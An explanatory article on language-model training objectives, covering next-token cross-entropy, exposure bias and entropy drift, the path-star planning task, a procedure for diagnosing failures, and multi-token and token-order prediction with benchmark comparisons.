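# Training language models beyond next-token prediction: changing the prediction target, scoring whole responses, and rewarding reasoning

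## What next-token training scores, and what it leaves out

Next-token prediction is the standard method for training large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. The model is given the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece, or token. Training then adjusts the model to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Repeating this over trillions of tokens gives the model most of its knowledge and command of language. Since at least the mid-2010s, researchers have also looked for training signals that depend on more than the next token, such as harder prediction targets, scores for complete answers, or rewards for reasoning. The case for any of these depends on how much next-token prediction already measures, which critics sometimes underestimate.

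### The loss

The pieces are tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence on six openly released models, gives a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens for the five larger models and 64,256 for the smallest. The same text takes more tokens with the smaller vocabulary.

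Write a text as tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, and the tokens before position $t$ as $x_{<t}$. At each position the model, with parameters $\theta$, spreads a total probability of 1 over the vocabulary. The training loss, cross-entropy, takes the probability that fell on the true token, and averages minus its logarithm over the text:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

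A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69 (with natural logarithms), and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.61. Here is the calculation for the sentence "These berries are toxic.", with made-up probabilities:

| Text so far | True next token | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | These | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| These | berries | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| These berries | are | 0.50 | 0.69 |
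| These berries are | toxic | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| These berries are toxic | . | 0.80 | 0.22 |

The losses add up to 10.13, or 2.03 per token. The first column always holds the true text. After "These", the model may well have given "days" a higher probability than "berries", but its input at the next position still includes "berries". Researchers call this teacher forcing.

In 1951 Claude Shannon had people guess the next character of a passage from roughly the hundred before it, as the essay *The Objective Wars* recounts. He used their guesses to estimate that English carries between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character, compared with 4.75 bits for someone who knows only that there are 27 symbols. Shannon was measuring English and did not train a model. In 2003 Yoshua Bengio's network became the first neural model trained on next-token prediction to beat the older models built from counts of short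 word sequences.

### Why the token losses score the whole text

Multiply the five probabilities in the table and the result is 0.00004, or one in 25,000. By the chain rule of probability, that product is the probability the model gives to the entire sentence. Minus its logarithm is 10.13, the same number as the sum of the losses. In general

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = -\log\prod_{t=1}^{T}p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}) = -\log p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_T)$$

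Lowering a model's total token loss on a text raises the log-probability of the whole text by the same amount. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) explain what this means for the complaint that such models look only one token ahead. Sampling token by token from the true conditional probabilities reproduces any distribution over sequences, even one that only careful planners could have produced. A perfect next-token predictor can therefore represent planned text. Training may still fail to find that predictor, as it does on a small path-finding task that Bachmann and Nagarajan built.

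Their argument has sometimes been misreported. Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025), in the survey *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, credit them with the view that the chain rule "can break down", because the most likely next token need not begin the most likely sequence. The chain rule is an identity, so it holds for every distribution. The point about the most likely token is correct, but it concerns how to pick text from a model after training. Suppose token A has probability 0.6 and its best continuation 0.5, while token B has probability 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely next token, picks A and reaches a sequence of probability 0.30, even though nothing is wrong with the model's probabilities. Starting with B would have reached 0.36.

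Schmidt (2019) points out in *Generalization in Generation* that teacher forcing follows from the same identity. Each factor in the product is conditional on the true preceding tokens, so computing the probability of the true text requires feeding the model those tokens.

### What the method does well

Next-token training has a target at every position in a text. The five-token sentence gives five targets, and each 8,000-token sequence in the K2 Team's pretraining gives about 8,000. BERT, Google's fill-in-the-blank model from 2018, computed a loss at only 15 percent of positions. The targets come from the text itself, so nobody has to label the data. Because the text is known in advance, a Transformer, the usual architecture for language models, can compute the losses at all positions in a sequence in parallel, without generating any text.

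Next-token training also behaves predictably. The K2 Team trained four models on 22 trillion tokens, and their normalized loss curves nearly coincided even though the models' sizes spanned nearly an order of magnitude. By contrast, Schmidt notes the "notorious variance" of gradient estimates when training on rewards, which arises because a model's own samples often earn little or no reward.

*Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) measures the difference in density in bits. If a model writes $k$ responses to a prompt and each is graded pass or fail, the rewards carry at most $k$ bits about the task. A written demonstration carries many more bits, but next-token training teaches the model to fit all of them, and only a fraction are relevant to doing the task well.

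### The stages of training

Developers apply the loss in successive stages. The K2 Team first pretrained its largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and scientific literature, much of it synthetic. In mid-training, the team continued with the same objective on about 1.9 trillion more carefully chosen tokens and increased the amount of text the model can process at once from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens. In post-training, it trained separate copies for five domains, including search and tool use. Each copy acted in an environment, a verifier scored the outcome, and updates made successful behaviour more likely. The team then merged the copies and finished with supervised fine-tuning, training on demonstrations of good responses.

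Supervised fine-tuning is still next-token prediction. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) compares its formula with that of pretraining, and the two differ only slightly. In fine-tuning, the model reads a prompt $x$, and the sum includes the terms $\log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ only for the tokens of the response $y$. This affects estimates of how far current models have moved away from the next-token loss. Post-training the largest K2 model took 13.3 days, with 8.6 spent on supervised fine-tuning and 4.7 on reinforcement learning, which trains on scored outcomes.

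Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report similar proportions in *Olmo 3* for a fully open family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. They pretrained the models on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then used 100 billion for mid-training and 50 or 100 billion for training on long documents. They followed this with fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning with checkable answers. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model took about 56 days to train, including about 47 days before post-training began.

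The names of training stages are loosely defined. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that mid-training has no standard definition and defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than the former and more than the latter. *Reinforcement Mid-Training* (2025) brings reinforcement learning into that phase. A stage's name therefore indicates when the training happened and roughly what text it used, but not which training signal.

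### What the loss leaves out

A finished model predicts each token from the ones it has already written, but under teacher forcing it practices only on true text. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) was early to describe this mismatch, which is now called exposure bias. Researchers disagree about how much harm it does. In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) compared a model's continuations of true text with its continuations of its own text. The continuations of its own text were worse, but only to a limited degree, and the damage did not seem to grow as the text got longer. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) treats generation as a case of imitation learning, where a learner copies an expert, and reports that errors do accumulate. The mismatch certainly exists, but both studies predate today's models,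 so neither can settle how large it is in a current one.

The loss also doesn't account for how serious an error is. Suppose the next word after "These berries are" is "toxic", and two models each give it a probability of 0.20. One puts 0.60 on "poisonous" and the other puts 0.60 on "delicious", but both get a loss of 1.61. This example overstates the problem a little, because over a large corpus the second model would have a higher loss on texts where the next word is "poisonous". But even then, the loss reflects how often a kind of error comes up, not its consequences. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) criticizes fine-tuning on human summaries for treating an invented fact the same as an unlucky choice among synonyms, and for making the model put probability on poor summaries as well as good ones.

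Results from Stiennon and colleagues suggest that the gap matters in practice. People preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human judgements to the human-written references 61 percent of the time. For a model ten times its size trained only to predict the references, the figure was 43 percent. Part of this kind of advantage comes from longer summaries. For a larger pair of models, Stiennon and colleagues estimated that length accounted for about a third of the difference.

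The next-token loss measures how well a model predicts a text, not whether the text is true. If a guidebook wrongly calls a berry safe, the loss rewards the model for predicting "safe". The loss also doesn't measure usefulness. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) calls the objective "misaligned" because predicting the next token of a web page differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

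Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that fitting a model to an error-free corpus still leads to false output. They classify statements as valid or invalid by the probability the model gives them, and show that the model's rate of generating errors is at least about twice its misclassification rate, minus correction terms that are small in the cases of interest. Misclassification is unavoidable when facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

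Kalai and colleagues stress that the proof applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, not only to those that predict one word at a time. A longer prediction target taken from the same text therefore leaves this gap unchanged. A test result or an expert's verdict adds information from outside the text, but it helps only if the scoring is sensible. A test that gives one point for a right answer and none for "I don't know" rewards the model for guessing.

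### Global signals and three routes to them

A global signal is a training signal whose value depends on a longer stretch of text than the next token. This definition applies at each position, because by the chain rule the summed next-token loss also covers the whole text. At one position, the ordinary loss needs only the context and the next token, while a global signal needs several later tokens, the complete response, or the outcome of running that response.

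Suppose a small programming problem is to return the second-largest distinct number in a list `xs`. The reference solution is `return sorted(set(xs))[-2]`, which removes duplicates, sorts the numbers in ascending order and takes the second from the end. Next-token training scores each token of that line in turn.

One approach changes the prediction target. Just after `return`, the model must predict several of the next tokens at once, or a summary of the rest of the line, which pushes it to commit early to removing duplicates. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that models trained to predict several tokens at once did better than models trained to predict one at finding paths through graphs, solving the arithmetic puzzle Countdown and solving logic problems.

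Another method is to score whole responses. The model writes its own function, and a checker runs it on `[3, 1, 2]` and `[5, 5, 4]`, which should give 2 and 4. A response that omits `set` is nearly identical to the reference, but it fails because it returns 5 on the second list. A response that uses a loop and different names may pass even if it shares almost no tokens with the reference. Where no checker exists, a reward model trained on human or expert judgements can supply the score. Either way, the whole response gets a single score, and training needs a way to determine which tokens earned it.

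The remaining approach rewards reasoning. Before writing the code, the model writes that duplicates count once, so it should drop them, sort the values, and take the second from the end. Training scores this written reasoning, for instance by judging each step or by checking whether the reasoning makes the correct code more probable.

These routes overlap. That last check uses the next-token loss as the reward, and a score for the final program also indirectly rewards whatever reasoning came before it. The mathematics overlaps too. Schmidt describes a reinforcement-learning formula, from Tan and colleagues, that becomes ordinary next-token training under one choice of reward and settings.

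Wyatt and colleagues divide the field differently, into five families: multi-token prediction, planning before writing, reasoning in continuous internal states, refining a whole text in parallel (as diffusion models do), and architectures other than the Transformer. They sort methods by how a model produces text, and they looked for methods that work in units larger than a token. Much of their material concerns what a model predicts. They have no family for scoring complete responses or rewarding reasoning, although post-training now relies on such scores. The architecture family fits poorly with a question about training signals, because Mamba, one of its examples, can learn from the same loss as a Transformer. When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained both with teacher forcing on their path-finding task, both failed. Wyatt and colleagues acknowledge that their families overlap, since some diffusion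 models also plan before they write.

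## Diagnosing a failure that comes from next-token training

A language model can fail at a task that looks easy in at least two ways. It may have learned the task but made a small mistake while writing that spoiled everything after it, or training may never have taught it the task. Critics often blame next-token training for failures on such tasks, but Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that people confuse these two kinds of failure, which need different remedies. Retrying can help a model that made a mistake while writing, but it does little for one that never learned the task.

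### Small errors that compound

Most criticism of next-token models concerns slips. Suppose a model picks a wrong token 1 percent of the time. The chance that it writes 200 tokens without an error is $0.99^{200} = 0.134$, so the chance of at least one error is about 87 percent. In general, with an error rate $\epsilon$ and a length of $L$ tokens,

$$P(\text{no error}) = (1-\epsilon)^{L}$$

This calculation makes three assumptions, each of which can be false: that errors are independent, that only one answer is right, and that the model can't recover from a mistake.

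Real errors may cluster in answers to hard questions. If nine answers in ten had no errors and the tenth had an error rate of 10 percent per token, the average rate would still be 1 percent, but only about 10 percent of answers would contain an error. The assumption that there is a single right answer is reasonable for a phone number, but a program or a story can differ from the reference and still be good.

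Recovery makes an even larger difference. Suppose a perfect checker inspects the text every 20 tokens and has the model redo any faulty stretch. Each stretch is free of errors 82 percent of the time, so the model needs about 245 tokens on average to finish. If the checker inspected only complete answers, the model would need about 1,490. The 87 percent therefore follows from the assumptions, and whether a real model's text gets worse with length has to be measured.

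### Testing for drift

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proposed a test that needs no labels. It compares how uncertain a model is about its own text with how well it predicts human text. At position $t$, the two quantities are

$$H_t = \mathbb{E}_{\hat y \sim p_\theta}\left[-\log p_\theta(\hat y_t \mid \hat y_{<t})\right], \qquad L_t = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \text{human}}\left[-\log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

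$H_t$ is the entropy of the model's generated text, and $L_t$ is its ordinary loss on human text. If the model matched the distribution of human text exactly, $H_t$ and $L_t$ would be equal at every position. If $H_t$ rises while $L_t$ stays flat, the model's text is drifting away from human text.

Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, was much less certain about the next word in its own long generations than in human text. The effective number of plausible next words was 61.2 in its generations and 23.7 in human text. They also proved that in the worst case this gap can grow with the square root of the text's length, so a low loss does little to prevent a large gap. *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026) starts from the same bound and proposes a fix in decoding, the step that picks tokens from the model's probabilities.

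Drift persists in larger models. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) ran the test on four model families, from about half a billion to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 128 tokens of context and drew 5,000 samples of up to 1,024 tokens. Entropy rose with length, while the loss on human text stayed flat or fell slightly. On Wikipedia articles and stories, the gap between the two scaled roughly as model size to the power −0.05, so a model ten times larger has a gap only about 11 percent smaller. On code, the exponent was about −0.3, so the same increase in size roughly halves the gap.

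Cao and colleagues suggest that rare tokens cause the drift. A model has to give some probability to a huge number of them, and when it writes one, it must continue from a text unlike those it trained on. Ordinary prose has more rare tokens than code, which fits the difference in scaling, though three datasets are too few to establish the link.

In experiments by He and colleagues, the damage from exposure bias did not seem to grow with the length of the text. Measured by entropy, it does grow, at least when pretrained models sample from their unadjusted probabilities. Finished chatbots behave differently. Cao and colleagues found that training on instructions and lowering the sampling temperature, which favours likely tokens, both reduce entropy. Both also raise the loss on human text, a sign of less varied output, and the largest instruction-trained models ended up with too little entropy.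 Cao and colleagues also prove that a procedure could remove the drift without raising the loss, but it is too slow to use.

### When training never teaches the task

The compounding-error explanation depends on the model predicting each token well when the text so far is correct. On Bachmann and Nagarajan's path-finding task, models trained on next-token prediction fail to learn this.

A path-star graph has a start node with several separate paths leading out of it. The model reads a shuffled list of the links, the start node, and a goal node at the end of one path. It must then write the path from start to goal. Suppose the paths are 10 → 3 → 7 → 5 and 10 → 8 → 1 → 6, and the goal is 5. The model might read the links as 7→5, 10→8, 3→7, 1→6, 10→3, 8→1, and it should write 10, 3, 7, 5. Working backward from the goal is simple because only one link leads into each node after the start. The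 link into 5 comes from 7, the link into 7 comes from 3, and the link into 3 comes from the start.

Under teacher forcing, however, the model sees the true path so far at each step:

| True path so far | Next node | Easiest way to predict it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | Trace the path back from the goal |
| 10, 3 | 7 | Find the link that starts at 3 |
| 10, 3, 7 | 5 | Find the link that starts at 7, or copy the goal |

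Once the input includes node 3, the model can find 7 by looking up one link, wherever the path ends. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from his trainer. Because the shortcut is simple, the model learns it quickly. The loss on the later nodes then falls to almost zero, so they provide almost no further training signal.

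That leaves node 3 as the only target that requires tracing the path. To predict it, the model must chain several backward steps, and one wrong step makes the result no better than a guess, so a nearly correct method gets no credit. With $C$ candidate operations for each of $l$ steps, there are $C^l$ combinations to search, or 10,000 for ten candidates and four steps. Predicting the later nodes could have taught the model these steps one at a time, but it already predicts those nodes using the shortcut.

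Bachmann and Nagarajan used 200,000 graphs with node labels drawn from 100 numbers. They trained a small Transformer and a Mamba model from scratch, and fine-tuned a pretrained GPT-2 large. The models fitted the training data perfectly, except on graphs with 20 paths. On new graphs of the same shape, they found the right path about $1/d$ of the time, where $d$ is the number of paths, which is no better than guessing. With five paths, the three models scored 19.1, 20.2 and 19.4 percent. Training the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data did not help.

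Several further checks support this explanation:

- Given a random first node, the models followed its path to the end almost every time, even when it led away from the goal.
- Given the correct first node, the small Transformer stayed accurate on paths of 40 nodes, which rules out compounding error as the main cause.
- A GPT-2 trained to predict only the first node also guessed. The shortcut therefore does not make the first node harder in itself. It removes the help that the later nodes could have given.

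Average token accuracy can hide this failure. On graphs with five paths of five nodes each, a model that guesses the first step and looks up the rest gets 84 percent of tokens right when it is given the true path so far, but it gets only 20 percent of complete paths right.

### Hiding the prefix and reversing the path

Bachmann and Nagarajan tried two changes. In teacherless training, they replaced the true path in the input with copies of a dummy token, so the model had to predict every node from the graph alone and couldn't use the shortcut. In reversed training, they kept teacher forcing but had the model write the path from goal to start, so each node follows from a single lookup and the model faces no hard choice at the beginning.

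GPT-2 large had these accuracies on new graphs, in percent:

| Graph | Guessing | Standard | Teacherless | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 paths of 5 nodes | 50 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 paths of 20 nodes | 50 | 49.2 | 0.0 | 99.9 |
| 5 paths of 5 nodes | 20 | 19.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |
| 10 paths of 5 nodes | 10 | 10.3 | 97.8 | 99.8 |
| 20 paths of 5 nodes | 5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 99.9 |

Reversal also worked for the models trained from scratch, except on graphs with 20 paths. With teacherless training, the small Transformer learned only the easiest graph, and Mamba learned none. In most of these failures the model could not fit its training data, which is a different problem from fitting the data and then guessing on new graphs. Where teacherless training did work, predictions became accurate first for the nodes nearest the goal, as expected if the model had learned to work backward.

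Reversal is the more dependable fix here, but someone has to know the right order in advance. That is possible for addition, where the usual method works out the last digit first, while a story has no obvious right order. On three-digit sums, Bachmann and Nagarajan found that hiding the answer sped up learning and that reversing the digits sped it up slightly more.

### Replies to the path-star result

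Other researchers have reproduced the failure, though its cause is disputed. In *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, Frydenlund (2024) used two million graphs and 11 runs per setting, and no run learned the original task. *Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* (2025) also reports that next-token training does poorly on such graphs.

Frydenlund pointed to how the task presents the graph. When the links of each path stayed together in order, and the question came before the graph, the same kind of model succeeded in all 11 runs with two to five paths. The shortcut was still available, so it can't cause the failure by itself. The orderly layout weakens this evidence, though, because it lets a model find the first node by jumping back a fixed number of positions from the goal. Frydenlund also proved that a standard left-to-right Transformer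 can represent a solution when the links are shuffled, so the difficulty is in learning it.

In a later paper, Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, kept the links shuffled and generated new graphs throughout training. The original task remained unlearnable even with nine nodes, but several modest changes made small graphs learnable:

- masking or replacing some of the true nodes in the input
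- naming any node on the path as the goal during training, instead of always the last one
- training on paths of different lengths
- training on branching trees and then testing on plain paths

Frydenlund's explanation is that each change creates easier subtasks. Tracing back from a goal two steps away is part of tracing back from a goal four steps away, so a model can learn the shorter task first. The original task has only one length and one kind of goal, so it has no easier subtasks to learn first. Nearer goals and varied lengths are the most informative cases because they keep both the standard loss and the shortcut.

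Other experiments suggest that planning isn't the hard part. Frydenlund trained models to list the first and last node of every path before answering. The models could start the list with a correct first node but couldn't identify the last node of the same path, even though finding it only requires following the path, without choosing between paths.

These results weaken the broad claim that next-token training can't teach this kind of lookahead. But all the fixes stopped working as the graphs grew, and on the original data the standard loss still fails where another loss succeeds. Bachmann and Nagarajan had also acknowledged that specific workarounds might exist, and argued that next-token training could still be less efficient.

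Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested that idea on open-ended tasks in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*. In one task, a model learns a hidden family structure and must write new triples of two siblings followed by their parent. The easy way to produce a triple is to choose the parent first and then two of its children. Under teacher forcing, though, the model can identify the parent from the siblings it has seen, so it doesn't need to learn to choose the parent first. It must instead learn which children are siblings. If each parent has 10 children, the model has to learn roughly 100 pairs per parent rather than 10 parent-child links.

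Models trained with next-token prediction still learned these tasks, but less well. The researchers measured the share of outputs that were valid, new and distinct. For a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, adding teacherless training raised this share nearly fivefold on the sibling task and on a task of finding triangles in a memorized graph. The gains were much smaller or absent in an 86-million-parameter Transformer. Reversing the order would help on the sibling task, but no order is favourable for the triangle task or two others in the study.

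### How far synthetic graphs speak for ordinary text

The path-star task is unusually hard to learn with next-token training. Its labels have no meaning, its links are in random order, and each choice after the first takes only a single lookup. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) calls it a "minimal textbook adversarial example". In ordinary text, later words are rarely so easy to predict from the words just before them, so they probably still carry information about the overall plan. Besides long plans, a large corpus contains short and easy ones, the kind of subtasks that helped in Frydenlund's experiments.

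Bachmann and Nagarajan conjecture that the same failure would affect plot twists, which an author has to plan before writing the scenes that set them up. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the problem extends to everyday text generation. The closest evidence comes from Nagarajan and colleagues, who fine-tuned GPT models on news summaries. Teacherless training consistently improved summary quality. At a given quality, it also made the larger models' summaries slightly more varied on one dataset, but this effect was not always visible on another and did not hold for smaller models.

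Nagarajan and colleagues also argue that failure on a minimal task guarantees failure on more complex ones. Frydenlund's trees are a counterexample: models that could not learn paths when trained on paths did learn them when trained on more complicated graphs. The path-star result therefore shows that next-token training can fail in this way, but not how often it does in practice. Researchers also use the path-star task to compare new objectives, as *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) does for a method that predicts internal summaries. These comparisons call for the same caution, since Frydenlund considers the task unsuitable for judging how well a method plans.

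### Finding the cause of a failure

A different loss and better training data both help with the path-star failure, so improvement under a new objective doesn't prove that the old one was the only problem. The procedure below changes one thing at a time and leaves the changes that need the most resources until last.

1. Compare accuracy on the training examples, on new examples of the same kind, and on examples of a different kind. A model that can't fit its training examples may be too small or need longer training, or its objective may be too hard to optimize. If it fails only on the different kind, the training data probably lacked coverage. If it fits the training examples but fails on new ones of the same kind, either the data or the objective could be responsible.

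2. Give the model the correct text so far and record its accuracy at each position, then let it write unaided. If it is accurate with correct text but gets worse with length on its own, the problem is in generation. If it guesses at one early decision and gets nearly everything after it right, suspect a shortcut. To check, supply a wrong early decision and see whether the model carries on regardless. This only works where the prompt determines the right choice, because many words in open-ended text are unpredictable for good reasons.

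3. For a generation problem, leave the model unchanged and vary the decoding. Try a lower temperature, allow the model to revise, or draw several answers and check them. Compare the results with guessing, since five random tries at a five-path graph succeed 67 percent of the time. For a pretrained model, the entropy test shows whether drift is involved. It requires a few thousand samples at temperature 1, without any filtering of unlikely tokens.

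4. For a training problem, keep the loss and vary the data and the model size. Add examples, include easier versions of the task, and change the order of information in the prompt. Use several random seeds. When Frydenlund tried nearer goals in a setup like the original one, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded, so a single run would probably have suggested that the method didn't work.

5. If the failure persists, change the objective while keeping the data, model and computing budget fixed. Reversing the answer is a cheap first probe, because quick success shows that the model can learn the individual steps. A consistent gain from teacherless training or from predicting several tokens is better evidence that the next-token loss was the bottleneck. Repeat the comparison with more data, because Nagarajan and colleagues expect the advantage to shrink as the training set grows.

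## Predicting several future tokens at once

Multi-token prediction keeps the ordinary next-token loss and adds losses for tokens further ahead. Developers of large open models have used it widely since DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 with it in 2024. They use it because the added losses may make the model more capable and the output modules that come with them can speed up text generation, though a model can gain either benefit without the other.

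### The loss

At each position, $n$ output heads predict the next $n$ tokens. If $p_\theta^{(i)}$ is the prediction for the token $i$ places ahead, the loss is

$$L_n = -\sum_{t}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_\theta^{(i)}(x_{t+i}\mid x_{\le t})$$

With $n = 1$, this is next-token training. Suppose the model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2. Their losses are 0.22, 0.69 and 1.61, so the total loss at this position is 2.53, compared with 0.22 in next-token training. The hardest token to predict accounts for almost two thirds of the total.

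Developers usually shrink the added losses with a weight $\lambda$. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) averages them over the $D$ additional tokens and multiplies the average by $\lambda$. With $D = 2$ and $\lambda = 0.3$, the loss at the same position is $0.22 + 0.15 \times (0.69 + 1.61) = 0.57$.

### Parallel heads and sequential modules

*Better & Faster Large Language Models via Multi-token Prediction* (Gloeckle, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, 2024) attaches the heads in parallel. Most of the Transformer forms a shared trunk, which turns the text so far into an internal state. Each head is one further layer that takes this state and predicts the token a different number of positions ahead. The heads share the final matrix that converts a state into scores for the vocabulary. During training, the heads run one after another to save memory, so that only one head's vocabulary scores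 are stored at a time.

Each parallel head predicts its token without access to the other heads' predictions, so it learns a marginal probability, averaged over the tokens that might come in between. Suppose a text continues with "New York" half the time and "Los Angeles" the other half. The first head gives "New" and "Los" 0.5 each, and the second gives "York" and "Angeles" 0.5 each. Multiplying these probabilities gives "New Angeles" a probability of 0.25, although it never occurs. More training won't fix this, because both heads' marginal probabilities are already correct. The error doesn't affect ordinary generation, which uses only the first head.

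DeepSeek-V3 predicts the additional tokens in sequence. The first module takes the trunk's state at position $t$, joins it to the embedding (the vector representation) of the true next token $x_{t+1}$, and passes the result through one Transformer block to predict $x_{t+2}$. If $x_{t+1}$ is "New", for example, the module can learn to predict "York". A second module would take the first module's state and the embedding of $x_{t+2}$ to predict $x_{t+3}$, and so on.

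This makes the module's task easier than a parallel head's. The module predicts $x_{t+2}$ from all the text up to $x_{t+1}$, as the main model does one position later, but with a single block in place of the full network. The trunk's state only has to contain enough information for that small block to make the prediction. DeepSeek-V3 used one module, so it predicted two tokens per position. The module's loss had a weight of 0.3 for the first 10 trillion training tokens and 0.1 for the remaining 4.8 trillion.

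### What the 2024 experiments found

Gloeckle and colleagues trained models of six sizes, from 300 million to 13 billion parameters, on at least 91 billion tokens of code. Multi-token prediction hurt the small models and helped the large ones. The 13-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 12 percent more problems on HumanEval and 17 percent more on MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, than a comparable model trained on next-token prediction.

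For 7-billion-parameter models trained on 200 billion tokens of code, the best number of predicted tokens depended on the test. These are the percentages of problems solved with one attempt:

| Tokens predicted | MBPP | HumanEval | APPS (introductory) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0 | 22.8 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 30.3 | 22.2 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 33.8 | 24.0 | 1.6 |
| 6 | 31.9 | 20.6 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 3.5 |

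The gains were far larger for a model that read single bytes instead of tokens. Predicting eight bytes at once raised its MBPP score from 19.3 to 32.3 percent, but predicting 32 raised it only to 23.0. A byte is usually one character, so the next byte is often obvious from the spelling, and eight bytes cover only a word or two.

The advantage shrank with more training. After four passes through the code data, a trillion tokens in all, the model trained to predict four tokens at once still scored 2.4 points higher on MBPP but no higher on HumanEval with one attempt.

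Results on ordinary language were mixed. On six standard benchmarks, 7-billion-parameter models that predicted two tokens matched the next-token baseline, and those that predicted four did slightly worse. Both wrote summaries that overlapped with the reference summaries more than the baseline's did, though the margin narrowed as training data grew. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, predicting two tokens was better than next-token prediction after 200 billion training tokens but worse after 500 billion. *KORMo* (2025), a report on a Korean open model, also describes mixed results, in small models trained on 60 billion tokens of English. Multi-token prediction helped on some tasks, but next-token training was better on the multiple-choice tests ARC-Easy, PIQA and RACE.

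DeepSeek's own comparison was more favourable. On its larger test model, which had 229 billion parameters and trained on 540 billion tokens, adding the module raised HumanEval from 44.5 to 53.7 percent and GSM8K from 72.3 to 74.0, while the knowledge test MMLU fell from 67.5 to 66.6. The HumanEval gain is large, but scores on that benchmark change easily. On a model of the same size, DeepSeek raised HumanEval by 6.1 points just by changing how the network distributes tokens among its expert subnetworks, a change unrelated to predicting future tokens.

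The two teams also held different things constant. Gloeckle and colleagues removed one trunk layer for every head they added, which kept the number of parameters in training equal. Without the extra heads, the multi-token model is shallower than the baseline, which makes its wins on code more notable and its losses on language harder to interpret. DeepSeek put the module on top of an unchanged model. The finished models are the same size, but the one trained with the module used more computation per training token. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that DeepSeek's comparison ignores this extra training time.

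### Predicting order instead of exact tokens

*Predicting the Order of Upcoming Tokens Improves Language Modeling* argues that predicting the exact token several places ahead is too hard to be a useful training task. In a 16-million-parameter model with 16 heads, the heads that predicted further ahead had higher loss, and their loss fell more slowly. The paper proposes token order prediction, in which the model ranks vocabulary tokens by how soon they will next appear.

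A token that next appears $d$ positions ahead gets a target score of $W - d$, where $W$ is the window size. Tokens that don't appear within the window get no weight. A softmax turns the scores into target proportions, and a cross-entropy loss trains one extra output layer to match them.

The window was as long as the training sequence, but most of the target's weight falls on the next few tokens because the softmax divides a token's weight by $e$, about 2.7, for each step further away. If the upcoming tokens are all different, the next one gets about 63 percent of the weight, the second 23 percent and the third 9 percent, while all those past the fourth together get less than 2 percent. The target is therefore close to ordinary next-token prediction, which may be why quite different window sizes gave similar results, and why a 340-million-parameter model did best on most benchmarks when this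 loss had 90 percent of the total weight.

The researchers trained models of 340 million, 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters with each of four methods, on up to 104 billion tokens. The multi-token models predicted four tokens. The 7-billion-parameter models had these scores, in percent, with the last four rows measured after further training on mathematics or code:

| Benchmark | Next token | Parallel heads | Sequential modules | Token order |
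|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 67.4 | 65.9 | 66.0 | 68.7 |
| PIQA | 77.0 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 76.4 |
| TriviaQA | 24.3 | 23.4 | 18.5 | 30.9 |
| GSM8K | 53.5 | 50.8 | 7.5 | 55.6 |
| MATH | 21.7 | 19.3 | 6.4 | 20.4 |
| HumanEval, 16 attempts | 36.2 | 35.2 | 24.6 | 34.5 |
| MBPP, 16 attempts | 44.6 | 45.7 | 39.0 | 48.5 |

Token order prediction came first on eight of nine general benchmarks at 1.8 billion parameters and on seven of nine at 7 billion. At 7 billion parameters, it also beat next-token training on the math benchmark GSM8K and the coding benchmark MBPP, but not on MATH or HumanEval.

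Token order prediction's lead over next-token training is better supported than its lead over multi-token prediction. Both multi-token designs removed three trunk layers to make room for their heads, whereas token order prediction kept the full trunk. The sequential models' mathematics scores are also implausibly low, and the researchers suspect overfitting. Those models predicted four tokens with full weight on every loss, while DeepSeek-V3 predicted two and gave the second token's loss a weight of at most 0.3.

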